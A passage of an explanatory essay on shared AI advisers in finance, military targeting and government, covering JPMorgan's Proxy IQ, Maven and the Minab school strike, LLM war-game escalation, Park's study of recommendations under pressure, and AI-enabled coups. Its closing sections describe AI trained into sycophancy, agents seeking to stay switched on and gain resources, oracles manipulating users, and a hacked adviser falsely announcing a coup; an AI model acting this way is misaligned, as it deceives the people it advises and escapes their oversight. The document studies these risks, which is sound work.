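American officials have recently tried to weaken the proxy advisers. The Federal Trade Commission opened an antitrust investigation of ISS and Glass Lewis in November 2025, according to A&O Shearman's *Proxy Advisory Firms Under Siege* (2026). In December President Trump signed *Protecting American Investors from Foreign-Owned and Politically-Motivated Proxy Advisors*, an order directing the SEC to consider stricter rules. The order also directed the SEC to examine whether managers who follow the same adviser are in effect coordinating their votes, which could make them a "group" under securities law.

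That question is about advice being shared, but much of the order is about what the advice contains, and accuses the firms of promoting political agendas on diversity and the environment. The Justice Department was more careful in August 2026, when it withdrew a 1987 letter that had given ISS some reassurance about antitrust law. It called proxy advice "not inherently problematic", but objected to the concentration of the market and pointed out that ISS now also sells consulting services to companies.

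Several states have passed laws that require advisers to disclose more when they recommend against a company's management. A&O Shearman report that courts have temporarily blocked the laws in Texas, Kansas, Indiana and Oklahoma, partly because they don't require the same disclosure for advice that favours management. Such a law would give an adviser a reason to side with management, and this would affect all the adviser's clients at once.

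JPMorgan's asset-management arm, which manages more than $7 trillion, has stopped using proxy advisers for its votes at American companies. It had already stopped using their recommendations, and in January 2026 it dropped their vote-management services too, according to The Business Times' *JPMorgan replaces proxy advisers with AI for voting US shares*. Its in-house AI tool, Proxy IQ, now analyses data from more than 3,000 annual meetings. The Daily Upside's *J.P. Morgan Asset Management Votes With Its Feet on Proxy Advisors* reports that portfolio managers use the tool's data to guide their votes, so people apparently still decide. JPMorgan does not appear to have published how often the managers disagree with the tool.

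In *Jamie Dimon's bombshell on proxy advisory delivers a body blow*, Torrenzano (2026) worries that JPMorgan has made itself a new gatekeeper. In *JPMorgan's Split With Proxy Advisers*, the lawyer Rourke Reed (2026) expects votes to become more varied if other managers also build their own tools, though smaller ones may struggle to afford them. But the SEC director suggested that an AI agent could soon check hundreds of company proposals against a manager's stated values almost for free.

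If fifty managers did this with the same LLM, their votes would still differ wherever their values did. But if the LLM misread a clause in a merger agreement, all fifty would probably rely on the same misreading.

### What surveys measure and what regulators fear

A shared score can give more authority to the people who use it. Paravisini and Schoar (2013), in *The Incentive Effect of Scores*, ran a randomised trial at a bank that lends to small businesses. When the bank's credit committees had a computer-generated credit score, they became more productive and referred fewer decisions to managers. They also worked harder when they only expected to see a score later. Whether a lender's staff keep that authority depends on how they use the score. In its 2023 SCHUFA judgment, the EU's highest court held that a score can itself count as an automated decision if the lender draws strongly on it.

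A Bank of England and Financial Conduct Authority survey of 118 financial firms, published in November 2024, found that three quarters already used AI, up from 58% in 2022. The firms rated 62% of their AI uses as low in importance to the business and 16% as high. Just over half of the uses involved some automated decision-making, but only 2% were fully autonomous. Nearly half of the firms said they only partly understood the AI they used.

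About a third of the uses came from outside suppliers, and the top three suppliers of models accounted for 44% of those that firms named. So some firms share suppliers, but they may still make different decisions, because two banks can use one company's model for very different jobs.

Regulators' larger fears are about behaviour that nobody has measured well. The Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators internationally, warned in November 2024 that widespread use of the same models and data could make trading, lending and pricing more alike. The Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee gave a similar warning in April 2025, but added that AI might also make markets more efficient. In October 2025, the Financial Stability Board found that most authorities were at an early stage of monitoring AI use and lacked good data on it.

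Aladdin, a platform run by the investment manager BlackRock, is an older example of software shared on a very large scale. It records what a fund owns, estimates how those holdings would fare if interest rates rose or markets crashed, and handles trades. The Financial Times reported in 2020 that only a third of Aladdin's clients had $21.6 trillion of assets on the platform between them, and that its clients included BlackRock's biggest rivals, Vanguard and State Street.

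Aladdin mostly gives its clients information. A pension fund and a hedge fund can look at the same estimate of risk and reasonably do opposite things, because one needs safety and the other wants a higher return. Clients can also change many of the assumptions, but the ones they leave alone can expose them to the same error. If a standard model underestimates how far a certain kind of bond could fall, many funds may hold too much of it and lose more than they expected at the same time. There seems to be no public estimate of how much Aladdin changes what its clients buy, so this concern is plausible but has much less evidence behind it than the effect of ISS on pay votes.

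Central banks also use machine learning. The Bank for International Settlements, which serves them, describes uses in compiling statistics, analysing the economy, overseeing payments and supervising banks. Most of these tasks inform a committee or an inspector. But an inspector who uses a model from the same supplier as the bank being inspected loses some independence, as the audit office did in the flood-fund example.

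### Ten banks and one adviser

Suppose ten banks must each judge whether a type of loan is safe, and each has a 5% chance of getting it wrong. If their errors are unrelated, the chance that all ten are wrong is 0.05 to the tenth power, or about one in ten trillion. If they all follow one adviser who is wrong 5% of the time, that chance rises to one in twenty. The average number of mistaken banks is 0.5 in both cases, so measuring each bank's accuracy separately would not reveal the difference.

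The table adds two cases in between, with the banks divided equally among advisers whose errors are unrelated.

| Separate advisers | At least one bank wrong | Three or more wrong | All ten wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 40% | 1.2% | 1 in 10 trillion |
| 5 | 23% | 2.3% | 1 in 3.2 million |
| 2 | 9.8% | 9.8% | 1 in 400 |
| 1 | 5% | 5% | 1 in 20 |

When banks share an adviser, failures happen less often but hit many more banks at once. Whether this is worse overall depends on how many failures the financial system can absorb. If it can cope with two failed banks out of ten but not three, a crisis is about four times as likely when all ten share one adviser as when each has its own. Splitting the banks evenly between two advisers instead makes it twenty times less likely that all ten fail, but nearly doubles the chance that at least three fail, because either adviser can bring down five.

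A more accurate adviser doesn't necessarily solve this. If the shared adviser is wrong only 3% of the time, each bank makes fewer mistakes than it would alone, but the chance that three or more are wrong at once is 3%, compared with 1.2% if the ten banks decide separately. Each bank has a good reason to use the shared adviser, and none bears all of the risk created when the others do the same.

Checking the advice makes it much less likely that every bank is wrong at once, but barely less likely that several are. Suppose ten banks share an adviser that is wrong 5% of the time, and each bank independently catches half of its errors and never rejects good advice. The chance that all ten are wrong falls from 5% to about one in 20,000. But when the adviser is wrong, there is still a 95% chance that at least three banks miss the error, so the chance of losing three or more banks falls only from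 5% to 4.7%.

Even if financial firms use AI models from different companies, those models may still make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 LLMs and found that on one set of test questions, two models that were both wrong gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. On a question with three wrong options, unrelated mistakes would match only about a third of the time. Larger and more accurate models had especially similar errors, even when different companies had built them. Something similar happened in August 2007, when several investment funds that traded on separately built statistical models lost heavily in the same week. The economists Khandani and Lo think that one fund's forced sales hurt others that had arrived at similar holdings.

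The comparison with ten independent banks also overstates how independently bankers decide. They read the same newspapers, hire from the same universities and watch what their rivals do. Scharfstein and Stein showed in *Herd Behavior and Investment* (1990) that a manager can protect her reputation by copying others, because people blame her less for a mistake that everyone made. Herding of this kind contributed to the mortgage crisis. If human judgements are already closely correlated, moving to a shared AI adviser adds less risk than the table suggests.

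AI might even reduce herding. Hansen and Lee (2025), in *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI*, put LLMs through trading experiments designed for people. The LLMs relied more on their own private information than people had, and less on what other traders were doing, although they did herd when instructions to maximise profit made it worthwhile. But each LLM in these experiments had private information, whereas ten banks that send the same market data to the same model may have very little.

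To test whether a second model would catch the first one's mistakes, a bank can run both on old loans and count the loans that both got wrong. If each is wrong on 5% of 10,000 loans and their errors are unrelated, both should be wrong on about 25 of the same loans. If they share 300 mistakes, the second model adds little. But the test covers only conditions that appear in the records. An American lender who tried it in 2005 would have had no data from a recent nationwide collapse in house prices.

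## What does human approval mean in AI-assisted targeting?

A bank eventually learns which of its loans were bad, but officers running an air campaign often don't find out whether their records about a target were correct. They also can't reverse a strike. The American and Israeli armed forces both insist that people decide what to attack. How much protection this gives depends largely on what those people can see and what they assume someone else has already checked.

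### From sensor data to a signature

The Pentagon began Project Maven in 2017 to sort through drone footage. Its successor is the Maven Smart System, a decision support system from the company Palantir. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) describes how Maven combines data from radar, satellites, drones and intercepted communications on a single map. It identifies possible targets, ranks them, and proposes a unit and a plan for attacking each one. A commander then approves or rejects the plan. After a strike, the system reviews damage reports and can produce a new target list within minutes.

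Maven therefore does more than gather and analyse information. It also does much of the choosing between courses of action, which the cockpit research found harder to automate well.

Accounts differ on how much of this is AI. Forecast International's *AI in Iran* objects to calling Maven an "AI targeting system", because only some of its parts use AI and people select all the targets. It also argues that Claude, an LLM made by Anthropic, coordinates other parts of the system and does not recommend targets. Forecast International concedes that its picture of Maven's structure is partly speculative. Klare writes that since Claude was added to Maven in late 2024, commanders can use the combined system to list targets and rank them by importance. It may not matter much to a commander which component does the ranking, because if she sees 50 sites out of a possible 5,000, she depends on whatever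 chose those 50.

Traditionally, several offices shared the work of targeting. According to Forecast International, intelligence staff built a database of thousands of possible targets and a list of places not to strike, such as schools. Other specialists chose weapons, a lawyer advised the commander, and planners turned the results into orders. Each time a file changed hands, someone had a chance to notice a mistake. The Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026) reports that preparing lists of proposed targets used to take staff hours. Before the attack on Iran, Maven did much of that work in several minutes.

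### One target every 86 seconds

The United States and Israel began striking Iran on 28 February 2026. American forces hit 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, according to a Washington Post figure in The Conversation's *US military leans into AI for attack on Iran*. The White House put the total at more than 13,000 after 38 days. Admiral Brad Cooper, who led the campaign as head of US Central Command, said that AI tools had cut some processes from hours or days to seconds. He also said, "Humans will always make final decisions on what to shoot".

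A thousand targets in a day is one every 86 seconds. If 20 officers worked in parallel around the clock, each would have about 29 minutes per target. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, an Army team of that size used Maven to do work that had needed 2,000 people in 2003. But that was a demonstration several years before the war, so it doesn't show how many people reviewed the Iranian targets. It also compares only staff numbers, not how many mistakes each team made.

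Neither 86 seconds nor 29 minutes is enough to show that officers were rubber-stamping targets. Strikes on the first day of a war follow decisions that people made earlier, and analysts may have studied an air base for years. One review can cover several targets at the same site, and a radar station in a desert needs less thought than a building in a town. The time reviewers had each file open and the share of files they rejected would be better evidence, but the Pentagon does not appear to have published either figure.

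Targets prepared early can also become outdated, because a building's use can change after analysts finish the file. An officer reviewing an old file needs to know whether it is still accurate, and can't find that out by spending more time reading it.

### The school in Minab

On the first day of the war, two American Tomahawk missiles hit a primary school in Minab, in southern Iran. They killed more than 150 people, including at least 123 children, according to the Los Angeles Times. The school stood on land that had been part of a compound of the Revolutionary Guard, a branch of Iran's armed forces. Satellite images suggest that the school was walled off from the base by 2017, and a 2018 image shows brightly painted walls and a football pitch.

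Chatham House's *The Iran war highlights the creeping use of AI in warfare* (2026) recounts that the Trump administration first blamed Iran without providing evidence. Klare reports a preliminary assessment by Central Command that intelligence maps did not show the school's conversion to civilian use, and that the school was added to an AI-generated target list without adequate human supervision. In March, however, officials told The New York Times that new technology was unlikely to have caused the error, and attributed it to "human error in wartime". Both explanations could be true, because people failed to update the map and others failed to notice, whatever software compiled the list.

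A fuller account appeared in September, when officials involved in the Pentagon's internal investigation spoke anonymously to reporters. According to the Los Angeles Times, they described an accumulation of small failures:

- An intelligence analyst had noticed changes at the site as early as 2019, but logged them in a system with no connection to the main targeting database.
- The administration's demand for an overwhelming first attack left less time to finalise targets.
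- Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had dismantled most of the units that work to prevent civilian harm. Central Command's team had shrunk from ten people to one, and nobody from it reviewed the site.
- Some Central Command staff relied too heavily on Maven and expected it to flag stale or inconsistent intelligence.

It isn't clear why they expected this. Palantir said it isn't responsible for the underlying data or for identifying deficiencies in it, and that there is no evidence its software was at fault.

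If the officials are right, the staff made an error of omission, a form of automation bias, by taking the lack of a warning from Maven as a sign that the intelligence was sound. Palantir may well be right about its contract, but that would not have helped an officer who thought the software was doing a check that nobody was doing. Two people familiar with the contracts said that users often come to understand such tools differently from how the terms describe them.

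The United Nations' fact-finding mission on Iran gave a harsher account the same month, finding reasonable grounds to believe that the strike was a war crime, according to The Straits Times' *UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran*. The mission concluded that the United States had acted recklessly, knowing there was a substantial risk of hitting a civilian building. It also reported that the Americans had relied on inadequately verified intelligence suggesting that a senior Iranian commander was at the site. The Pentagon officials instead said that the site was still in the database under its old classification as a naval facility. Both explanations could be true, but they imply different failures. If planners were after a particular man, they were acting on a specific report about him, and the outdated classification explains only why nobody recognised the school.

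The Pentagon's report on the Iran school strike might settle whether staff relied too much on AI. In October, The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms* reported that the Pentagon planned to withhold it until after the elections at the earliest, and the Pentagon does not appear to have released it since. Until it does, the claim that staff relied too much on AI rests on officials whom the public can't question.

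Woodcock and Dorsey (2026), in *AI-Enabled Targeting and the Structural Strain on International Humanitarian Law*, argue that AI carried old intelligence into operational decisions faster and left fewer opportunities to verify it. They think asking whether an AI system mistook a school for a base is too narrow. The law of war requires those who plan an attack to do everything feasible to verify the target, and Woodcock and Dorsey think officers who only approve a system's output may no longer be able to meet that duty. They also cite a former Defense Intelligence Agency analyst, who said in a documentary that target files went years without review, although internal rules required a new check every three to five years.

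That testimony also suggests that much of the problem existed before Maven, and an older case supports this. In May 1999, during NATO's air war against Yugoslavia, American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and killed three people. The CIA had been trying to locate a Yugoslav arms agency, and its maps and databases did not show that the embassy had moved to the site. An intelligence officer raised doubts beforehand, but the strike went ahead. It was the only target the CIA proposed in the whole campaign, so its staff did not have a thousand files a day to review.

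The more convincing part of Woodcock and Dorsey's argument is that speed affects how many such errors become strikes. Suppose 1 target file in 100 is dangerously out of date and reviewers catch none. On average, a force that strikes 20 targets a day will make one such mistake every five days, while a force that strikes 1,000 a day will make ten on the first day, before anyone can learn from the first mistake.

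### Twenty seconds per person

Reviewers have described how they worked with an Israeli system called Lavender. In April 2024 the magazine +972 and the Hebrew-language site Local Call published the journalist Yuval Abraham's interviews with six Israeli intelligence officers who had served in the Gaza war. The officers said that Lavender rated how likely people in Gaza were to belong to the armed wings of Hamas or Islamic Jihad, and that at one point it marked about 37,000 people as suspected militants. The army reportedly approved its use after checking a sample of several hundred names and finding that about 90% were correctly marked.

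One officer told Abraham that he spent about 20 seconds on each target and had "zero added-value as a human, apart from being a stamp of approval". The main check was reportedly whether the target was a man.

If the 90% accuracy held for the whole list, about 3,700 of the 37,000 people did not belong on it. Checking that each person on the list was a man would remove only the women among those 3,700. At 20 seconds per person, five analysts working eight-hour days could check all 37,000 in just over five days. The officers also said that the number of people marked depended on where the army set the threshold, so whoever set it had made a large part of the decision before an analyst reviewed a single name.

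The Israeli military disputed this account. It said it did not use AI to identify terrorists or predict whether someone was one, that Lavender was a database for cross-referencing intelligence, and that its rules required analysts to examine each target independently. Chatham House quotes the military as saying that such systems are "merely tools for analysts in the target identification process".

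The officers' testimony is serious evidence about the units they served in, though six people can't establish how every analyst worked. Later articles repeat the officers' figures without adding support. For example, Harding's *AI at war in Iran* quotes an expert who treats the 10% error rate as a known fact, but the figure probably comes from the same interviews. In its reply, the military mostly described its rules, whereas the officers described what they did. Staff may lack the time for the independent examination that a rule requires, as Polish job centres found with a much less dangerous system. Records of how long analysts spent on each file would be far more informative than either side's description.

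### Two air-defence accidents

Air-defence crews have worked with automated advice for decades, often with only minutes to decide. On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes, while fighting Iranian gunboats, shot down an Iranian airliner over the Persian Gulf and killed all 290 people on board. The ship's captain decided to fire less than four minutes after hearing of a possible air threat.

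The Aegis system on the Vincennes correctly recorded that the aircraft was climbing, but members of the crew reported that it was descending towards them, as an attacking fighter might. The Navy's investigators concluded that under stress the crew had interpreted the data to fit the attack they expected. This is almost the opposite of excessive trust in a computer, which people often cite the case to illustrate. The equipment was partly at fault, however, because the crew had to compare successive altitude readings to work out whether the aircraft was going up or down.

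In March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, an American Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado jet and killed its two crew. The battery's computer had mistaken the Tornado for an incoming missile, and the operators had about a minute to decide whether it was right. A British inquiry blamed several things, including the software's broad criteria for recognising missiles and a probable fault in the signal that should have identified the Tornado as friendly. Ten days later another Patriot battery killed an American pilot. The Defense Science Board, a Pentagon advisory panel, found that the Patriot's operation was largely automatic and that the Army had trained its operators to trust the software.

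Operators might have spared the airliner if they had been ordered to trust the computer, and the Tornado if they had been ordered to doubt it. Training therefore has to teach operators when a system is likely to be wrong, which is harder than teaching them to trust or doubt it in general.

### A little knowledge of AI

*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2024) tested who is most likely to trust a machine in a task like the Patriot crew's. In the study, 9,000 adults in nine countries had to decide whether aircraft were friendly or hostile. Some then received a suggestion from an AI system or a human analyst and could change their answer.

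People who knew least about AI were slightly averse to its advice. Automation bias was highest among those with a little knowledge and levelled off among the most knowledgeable. Reliance also depended on the task's difficulty, participants' confidence in themselves, and whether Horowitz and Kahn had described the adviser as highly competent.

If the pattern holds for soldiers, a one-day introduction to AI could make an officer more likely to over-rely on it. But Horowitz and Kahn did not assign people their knowledge of AI at random, so some other trait of people who know a little about AI may explain their behaviour. The participants were also members of the public whose mistakes harmed no one, while real crews face consequences and train together for months. The Patriot crews show that such training can increase trust in the software as well as reduce it.

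### Language models in simulated crises

Governments use targeting software once they have decided to fight. Ministers and generals could also ask an LLM whether to threaten a rival, back down or attack, and researchers have used war games to study what it might recommend.

*Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera et al., 2024) had five LLMs play the leaders of eight imaginary countries. All five escalated to some degree in ways that were hard to predict, and in rare cases they used nuclear weapons. *Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth et al., 2024) compared LLMs with 214 national security experts in a fictional US-China crisis. The models and the experts agreed on a good deal, but the models could be more aggressive, and changes in the scenario significantly affected the models.

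Results from more capable models are no more reassuring. In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), Kenneth Payne of King's College London had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play 21 nuclear crisis games against one another. In 95% of the games, at least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, which are meant for the battlefield. Full-scale nuclear attacks were rare. The models sometimes reduced the violence, but none chose to give way to its opponent. GPT-5.2 was restrained when a game had no fixed end and much more aggressive when it faced a deadline. A real leader is most likely to want quick advice when there is a deadline, as the Kaiser did in 1914.

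In all three studies the LLMs made the decisions themselves, so the results don't show how a president would respond if an LLM recommended a nuclear strike. A game can also encourage players to try the dramatic moves it offers. *Critical Foreign Policy Decisions Benchmark* (Jensen and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to testing advice, because it asked several LLMs to choose between responses to hundreds of foreign-policy scenarios. Some models recommended escalation more often than others. Their recommendations also varied with the country they were advising, and were often less escalatory for China and Russia than for the United States and Britain. So a government that changes its supplier may unintentionally change how aggressive its advice is, and a minister who reads a single answer would be unable to tell.

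### More time or more targets?

Supporters argue that systems like Maven can make decisions more accurate. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, told a Palantir conference that Maven combines eight or nine systems that commanders used to consult separately. The Minab case partly supports this argument. The analyst's remarks from 2019 were in a system that the targeting database couldn't read, and software that connected the two might have shown them to a reviewer. CSET similarly finds that the main obstacle to extending such tools to ammunition supply and air mission planning is access to data, much of which individual units keep in slides and spreadsheets. It expects the tools to let fewer people do this work faster while maintaining quality and human judgement.

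Software could also give commanders longer to think. Suppose a headquarters has 100 staff hours a day and prepares 20 targets, which take three hours each to assemble. That leaves 40 hours for review, or two hours per target. If software cuts assembly to three minutes per target and the headquarters still strikes 20, it can spend almost five hours reviewing each one. If it uses the software to strike 200, review time falls to 27 minutes per target.

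The American command in Iran used much of the time its software saved to strike more targets. Officials told the Los Angeles Times that the aim was to paralyse Iran's military before it could respond. There can be good reasons for this, since an enemy who can't fire back kills fewer people, and a shorter war may spare civilians. But a commander who uses the saved time for more strikes can't also claim that the software has given her staff more time to check each target.

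People also make fatal mistakes without this kind of pressure. In August 2021 an American drone strike in Kabul killed ten civilians after the military misidentified its target, and the Biden administration responded by building up the civilian-harm teams that Hegseth later cut. According to the Los Angeles Times, it is unclear whether a review by such a team would have raised doubts about the Minab site. A review would at least have mapped the civilian surroundings, which might have revealed a school.

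After the strike, Palantir added functions to Maven that re-examine the intelligence behind a target and check for reasons to reject it. A person familiar with the work told the Los Angeles Times that the functions had already caught some anomalies. Central Command's staff had apparently thought Maven was already doing something like this. The functions' value will depend partly on how often they flag sound targets, because officers who see many false warnings may start to dismiss them.

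## Whose aims does the advice serve?

Some Central Command staff relied on Maven for a check it wasn't making, although nobody had designed it to mislead them. Such influence can do harm without serving anyone's purpose. The influence matters more if the advice leans the same way every time. It might favour the values of the company that supplies the system, the interests of the leader who controls it, or goals that the system picked up in training and nobody chose.

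### Values that come with the software

A company that builds an LLM first trains it to predict text, then trains it further to follow instructions and respect values such as honesty and safety, a stage developers call alignment training. Customers can write their own instructions for the finished model, but they usually can't redo its training. *Behavioural feasible set* (Park, 2026) examines how far a customer can still change the model's recommendations.

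Suppose a model has to choose between options A and B, and picks B in 90% of its answers when the question is neutral. The customer then adds context that favours A, such as a financial crisis. Park assumes that training limits how far the model's mix of answers can move from that starting point. The "behavioural feasible set" is every mix within that limit. A customer can reach different parts of the set by rewording the prompt, but only the vendor can make the set larger.

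The customer has to push B's share below half to reverse the recommendation. If B starts with a share of p, the distance to an even split is −½ ln(4p(1 − p)), which is 0.51 nats when p is 0.90, 1.61 nats at 0.99 and 2.76 nats at 0.999.

A nat is a unit of information, like a bit but with natural logarithms. Suppose ten answers split evenly between A and B. That result is 165 times as likely from a model that is evenly divided as from one that picks B 90% of the time. The natural logarithm of 165 is about 5.1, so the ten answers provide 5.1 nats of evidence that the model has shifted, or 0.51 nats per answer. If the model had originally picked B 99% of the time, the same result would be about 10 million times as likely from the evenly divided model, and at 99.9%, nearly a trillion times as likely.

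These thresholds show how far a model would have to move. To measure how far models can move, Park gave four of them 20 business decisions. In one, contamination at a food factory was below the legal limit but rising, and the firm could either keep producing and monitor it (A) or stop and find the source (B). Park then added a line or two about shareholders demanding profit, a looming bankruptcy or competitors who had already chosen A. Each model answered every version 50 times.

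| Model | Decisions where B led at first | B's average share in those decisions | B's share under pressure | Reversals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama before alignment training | 10 of 20 | 58% | 43% | 20 of 30 |
| Llama after alignment training | 19 of 20 | 92% | 82% | 5 of 57 |
| GPT | 20 of 20 | 100% | 74% | 15 of 60 |
| Claude | 20 of 20 | 100% | 98% | 1 of 60 |

Llama is the most informative case because Meta publishes versions from before and after this training, so Park could compare them with the same prompts. The training clearly changed what Llama recommends by default. Park also concludes that it made Llama's recommendations harder to change, but the evidence for that is weaker. Pressure lowered B's share by 15 percentage points before the training and by 10 points after it, and on these averages both shifts come to about 0.05 nats. The trained version's recommendations seem to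 have held mainly because they started much further from an even split. The untrained version picked B in 49% of its neutral answers overall, so its choices may have depended very little on what the options were.

GPT and Claude both picked B in every neutral answer, which gives them the same threshold, but GPT reversed far more often. When asked whether to make users fill in a non-essential data field, GPT went from always recommending against it to always recommending it once competitors had done so. A customer therefore can't tell from a model's consistent neutral answers alone whether its recommendation will hold under pressure. Claude's recommendations did seem to hold. In 59 of the 60 tests under pressure, it picked A in none of its 50 answers.

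### When should an adviser refuse to budge?

Claude reversed its recommendation in only one case, which was about giving long-term contractors employee benefits. It always recommended this until the firm was close to bankruptcy, and then never did. A shortage of money is a direct reason not to take on a new expense, but it doesn't reduce the danger of contaminated food. Park treats option A as serving a legitimate business aim in every scenario, including one where it meant selling elderly customers more add-ons they often didn't need. Many boards would want an adviser to resist that, so some of what the test counts as rigidity may be good judgement.

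The test has other limits. The models had to answer with a single letter, without giving reasons. The test used small versions of GPT and Claude (GPT-5 mini and Claude Haiku 4.5), and larger ones may behave differently. Option B is always the more cautious one in the published scenarios, so a model that tends to choose the second option would appear to prefer caution. A real customer could also give a model a long policy document or a legal opinion, which may influence it more than one line about shareholders.

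Park also had both versions of Llama rank five groups by priority in eight decisions, such as how to cut costs or where to move a factory. Before alignment training, Llama put shareholders first in 69% of its rankings and customers in 8%. Afterwards, it put shareholders first in 28% and customers in 42%. The training hardly made the priorities more equal. Park measured imbalance by adding up how far each group's average weight was from an equal share, and this total fell only from 0.316 to 0.300. A model that gave the same ranking every time would score 0.40.

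A firm that adopts either version therefore gets priorities it didn't choose. But this doesn't show that the advice benefits the vendor, and it is hard to see what Meta would gain if other companies favoured their customers over their shareholders. A more direct test would be to ask a model whether a ministry should renew its contract with the model's own maker, then ask the same question about a rival offering identical terms.

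Fixed limits can get in the way of lawful decisions. Park gives the example of an organisation that must allocate scarce medical resources by clinical criteria but can't get a model to endorse this because the model was trained against discrimination. Loosening the limits would help this organisation, but it could also help one that wants to hide a safety fault. GPT and Claude never reversed in the physical safety and honesty scenarios, which most people would probably welcome.

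Park also suggests that organisations may hand over their most contested decisions to a model because it rules some options out. If the finance and safety departments can't agree, a recommendation from software ends the argument without either having to give way. Over time, the organisation could lose practice in settling such disputes itself. Park offers this as a conjecture and didn't test it.

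### A leader who needs fewer officials

Fixed limits matter most when the customer is powerful enough to do serious harm. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue in Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) that advanced AI could remove an old check on rulers: their dependence on soldiers and civil servants who can object, leak or refuse. In 1973, for example, President Nixon's attorney general and his deputy both left office because they would not dismiss the prosecutor investigating the Watergate scandal. Another official did dismiss him, but public outcry forced Nixon to accept a new prosecutor, and Nixon resigned the following year.

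AI could weaken this check even if it only gives advice. Suppose a prime minister wants to find a legal way to weaken the electoral commission, and needs twelve officials and lawyers to work out how. If each has a 10% chance of objecting publicly or talking to a journalist, independently of the others, the plan has about a 28% chance of staying secret. If an AI system does the research and drafting and only two people have to know, that chance rises to 81%.

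The prime minister would still need people to carry out the plan, and they could refuse. This is why the most alarming scenarios in Forethought's report involve AI systems that replace soldiers and officials rather than advise them. These scenarios also assume AI that outperforms the best human experts in fields such as strategy, persuasion and hacking, which the report described in April 2025 as far beyond the systems of the time. The report supports its argument with historical parallels and invented scenarios, and cites no case of a leader using AI in this way.

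One of its scenarios does depend on advice. Most of a country's officers consult the same AI adviser because it is better than its competitors. A few plotters hack it, and it tells all its users at once that a coup has wide support in the army and has already succeeded. Coups often succeed by looking inevitable, so officers who would have resisted stay in their barracks. If the officers used several separate advisers, the plotters would have to hack most of them, and any they missed would contradict the rest.

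An AI adviser might also refuse to help, if its vendor has trained it to. Forethought wants AI systems to follow the law and decline to assist with coups. Such limits, fixed by the vendor, would partly check a leader as a stubborn official does. But a leader can look for a more compliant model, and GPT and Claude differed widely in Park's tests. A leader can also lie to the model. An official told that the supreme court has approved an order can phone the court, but an AI system may have only the information its user gave it.

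Officials sometimes obstruct rulers for bad reasons. Frederick the Great's officials, for example, ignored his decrees against serfdom. If AI helps an elected government question a hostile department's advice, it gives the leader more power over officials without weakening parliament or the courts, and many voters would approve.

Leaders have some reason to accept limits on obedient AI, because their successors would inherit the same AI. Forethought gives two precedents for this kind of restraint. George Washington and most later American presidents chose not to seek a third term. The Senate has also kept the filibuster, which lets a minority block most bills, although a simple majority could abolish it. These precedents are only mildly reassuring. A senator who votes to keep the filibuster expects to be in the minority again one day, but a leader who thinks AI can keep him in power has less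 reason to worry about his successors.

Such a leader would also have trouble controlling the AI. In an online discussion of *AI-enabled coups*, a commenter points out that someone who uses AI to seize power against most people's wishes can't easily ask those people to supervise the AI. He would then depend on an adviser he can't check instead of on his officials.

### Help for the weaker side

AI could also reduce a government's advantage over its opponents. Weber thought officials preferred a poorly informed parliament. An opposition party with a handful of researchers usually can't examine a whole budget before the vote, but AI could let it do so. Members of the public can also check a government's work, as the Estonian who found costly errors in draft legislation did.

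This narrows the gap if AI adds the same amount of labor to each side, but not if it multiplies the work each side already does. Suppose a government has 1,000 analysts and the opposition has 5, a ratio of 200 to 1. If AI gives each side the equivalent of 100 extra analysts, the totals are 1,100 and 105, and the ratio falls to about 10 to 1. If AI instead makes every analyst ten times as productive, the totals are 10,000 and 50, and the ratio is still 200 to 1. A government that can afford more computing power or has access to better models could increase its lead.

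AI probably works like extra analysts for reading published documents, since one researcher can have it check every clause of a bill. But much of a government's advantage comes from documents it doesn't publish. An opposition party can't ask an LLM to find the flaw in a ministerial submission the party has never seen. AI would therefore strengthen a parliament most where its members already have a legal right to those documents.

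### An AI that only answers questions

A system's training could also give it aims that neither its vendor nor its user intended. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) describes two ways this can happen. First, developers may reward the wrong thing because they can't state exactly what they want. If a vendor rewards an adviser whenever a minister accepts its recommendation, the system may learn to recommend whatever ministers already favour, which is one way sycophancy can arise. Second, a system may learn a goal that matches the intended one during training but differs from it later. If the popular policy was also the best one in every test case, developers couldn't tell whether the system had learned to choose good policies or popular ones.

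Bengio and colleagues worry most about AI agents. Staying switched on and gaining resources help with almost any goal, so a very capable agent might pursue both without being asked. The researchers argue that nobody has shown how to rule this out and that its probability is very hard to estimate.

An older proposal is to have a powerful AI system only answer questions. *Thinking Inside the Box* (2012), by Stuart Armstrong, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom, concluded that such an "oracle" would probably be safer than an AI system free to act, but still potentially dangerous, partly because it could manipulate people through its answers.

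An oracle is an AI system that gives advice under strict confinement. The confinement achieves very little if people carry out the oracle's recommendations without reading them. Competition also discourages confinement. In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016), the writer Gwern Branwen argues that systems that can act will be more useful than those that only inform, and will also learn faster because they can choose what to try next. The United Arab Emirates' plan to move half of government operations to AI agents fits this prediction, though it shows only intent.

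The answers also become harder to check as the system becomes more capable than its users. *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (Rost, 2026) discusses AI with binding authority, but the same problem arises with advice. Legislatures can safely delegate to a central bank because they can judge its performance and take the power back. A far more capable AI system might understand the legislature much better than the legislature understands it. People can reasonably follow an expert whose reasoning is beyond them if the expert has a good record, but they need an independent way to assess that record.

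### Scientist AI

Bengio and colleagues propose a different kind of question-answering system, called "Scientist AI". One part would produce theories to explain data, and another would use those theories to answer questions with probabilities. Developers would train the system to explain what people say and do, not to imitate or please them. If a minister gave a speech praising a flood wall, the system would treat the speech as an event with causes, such as an approaching election, and separately estimate whether the wall would hold.

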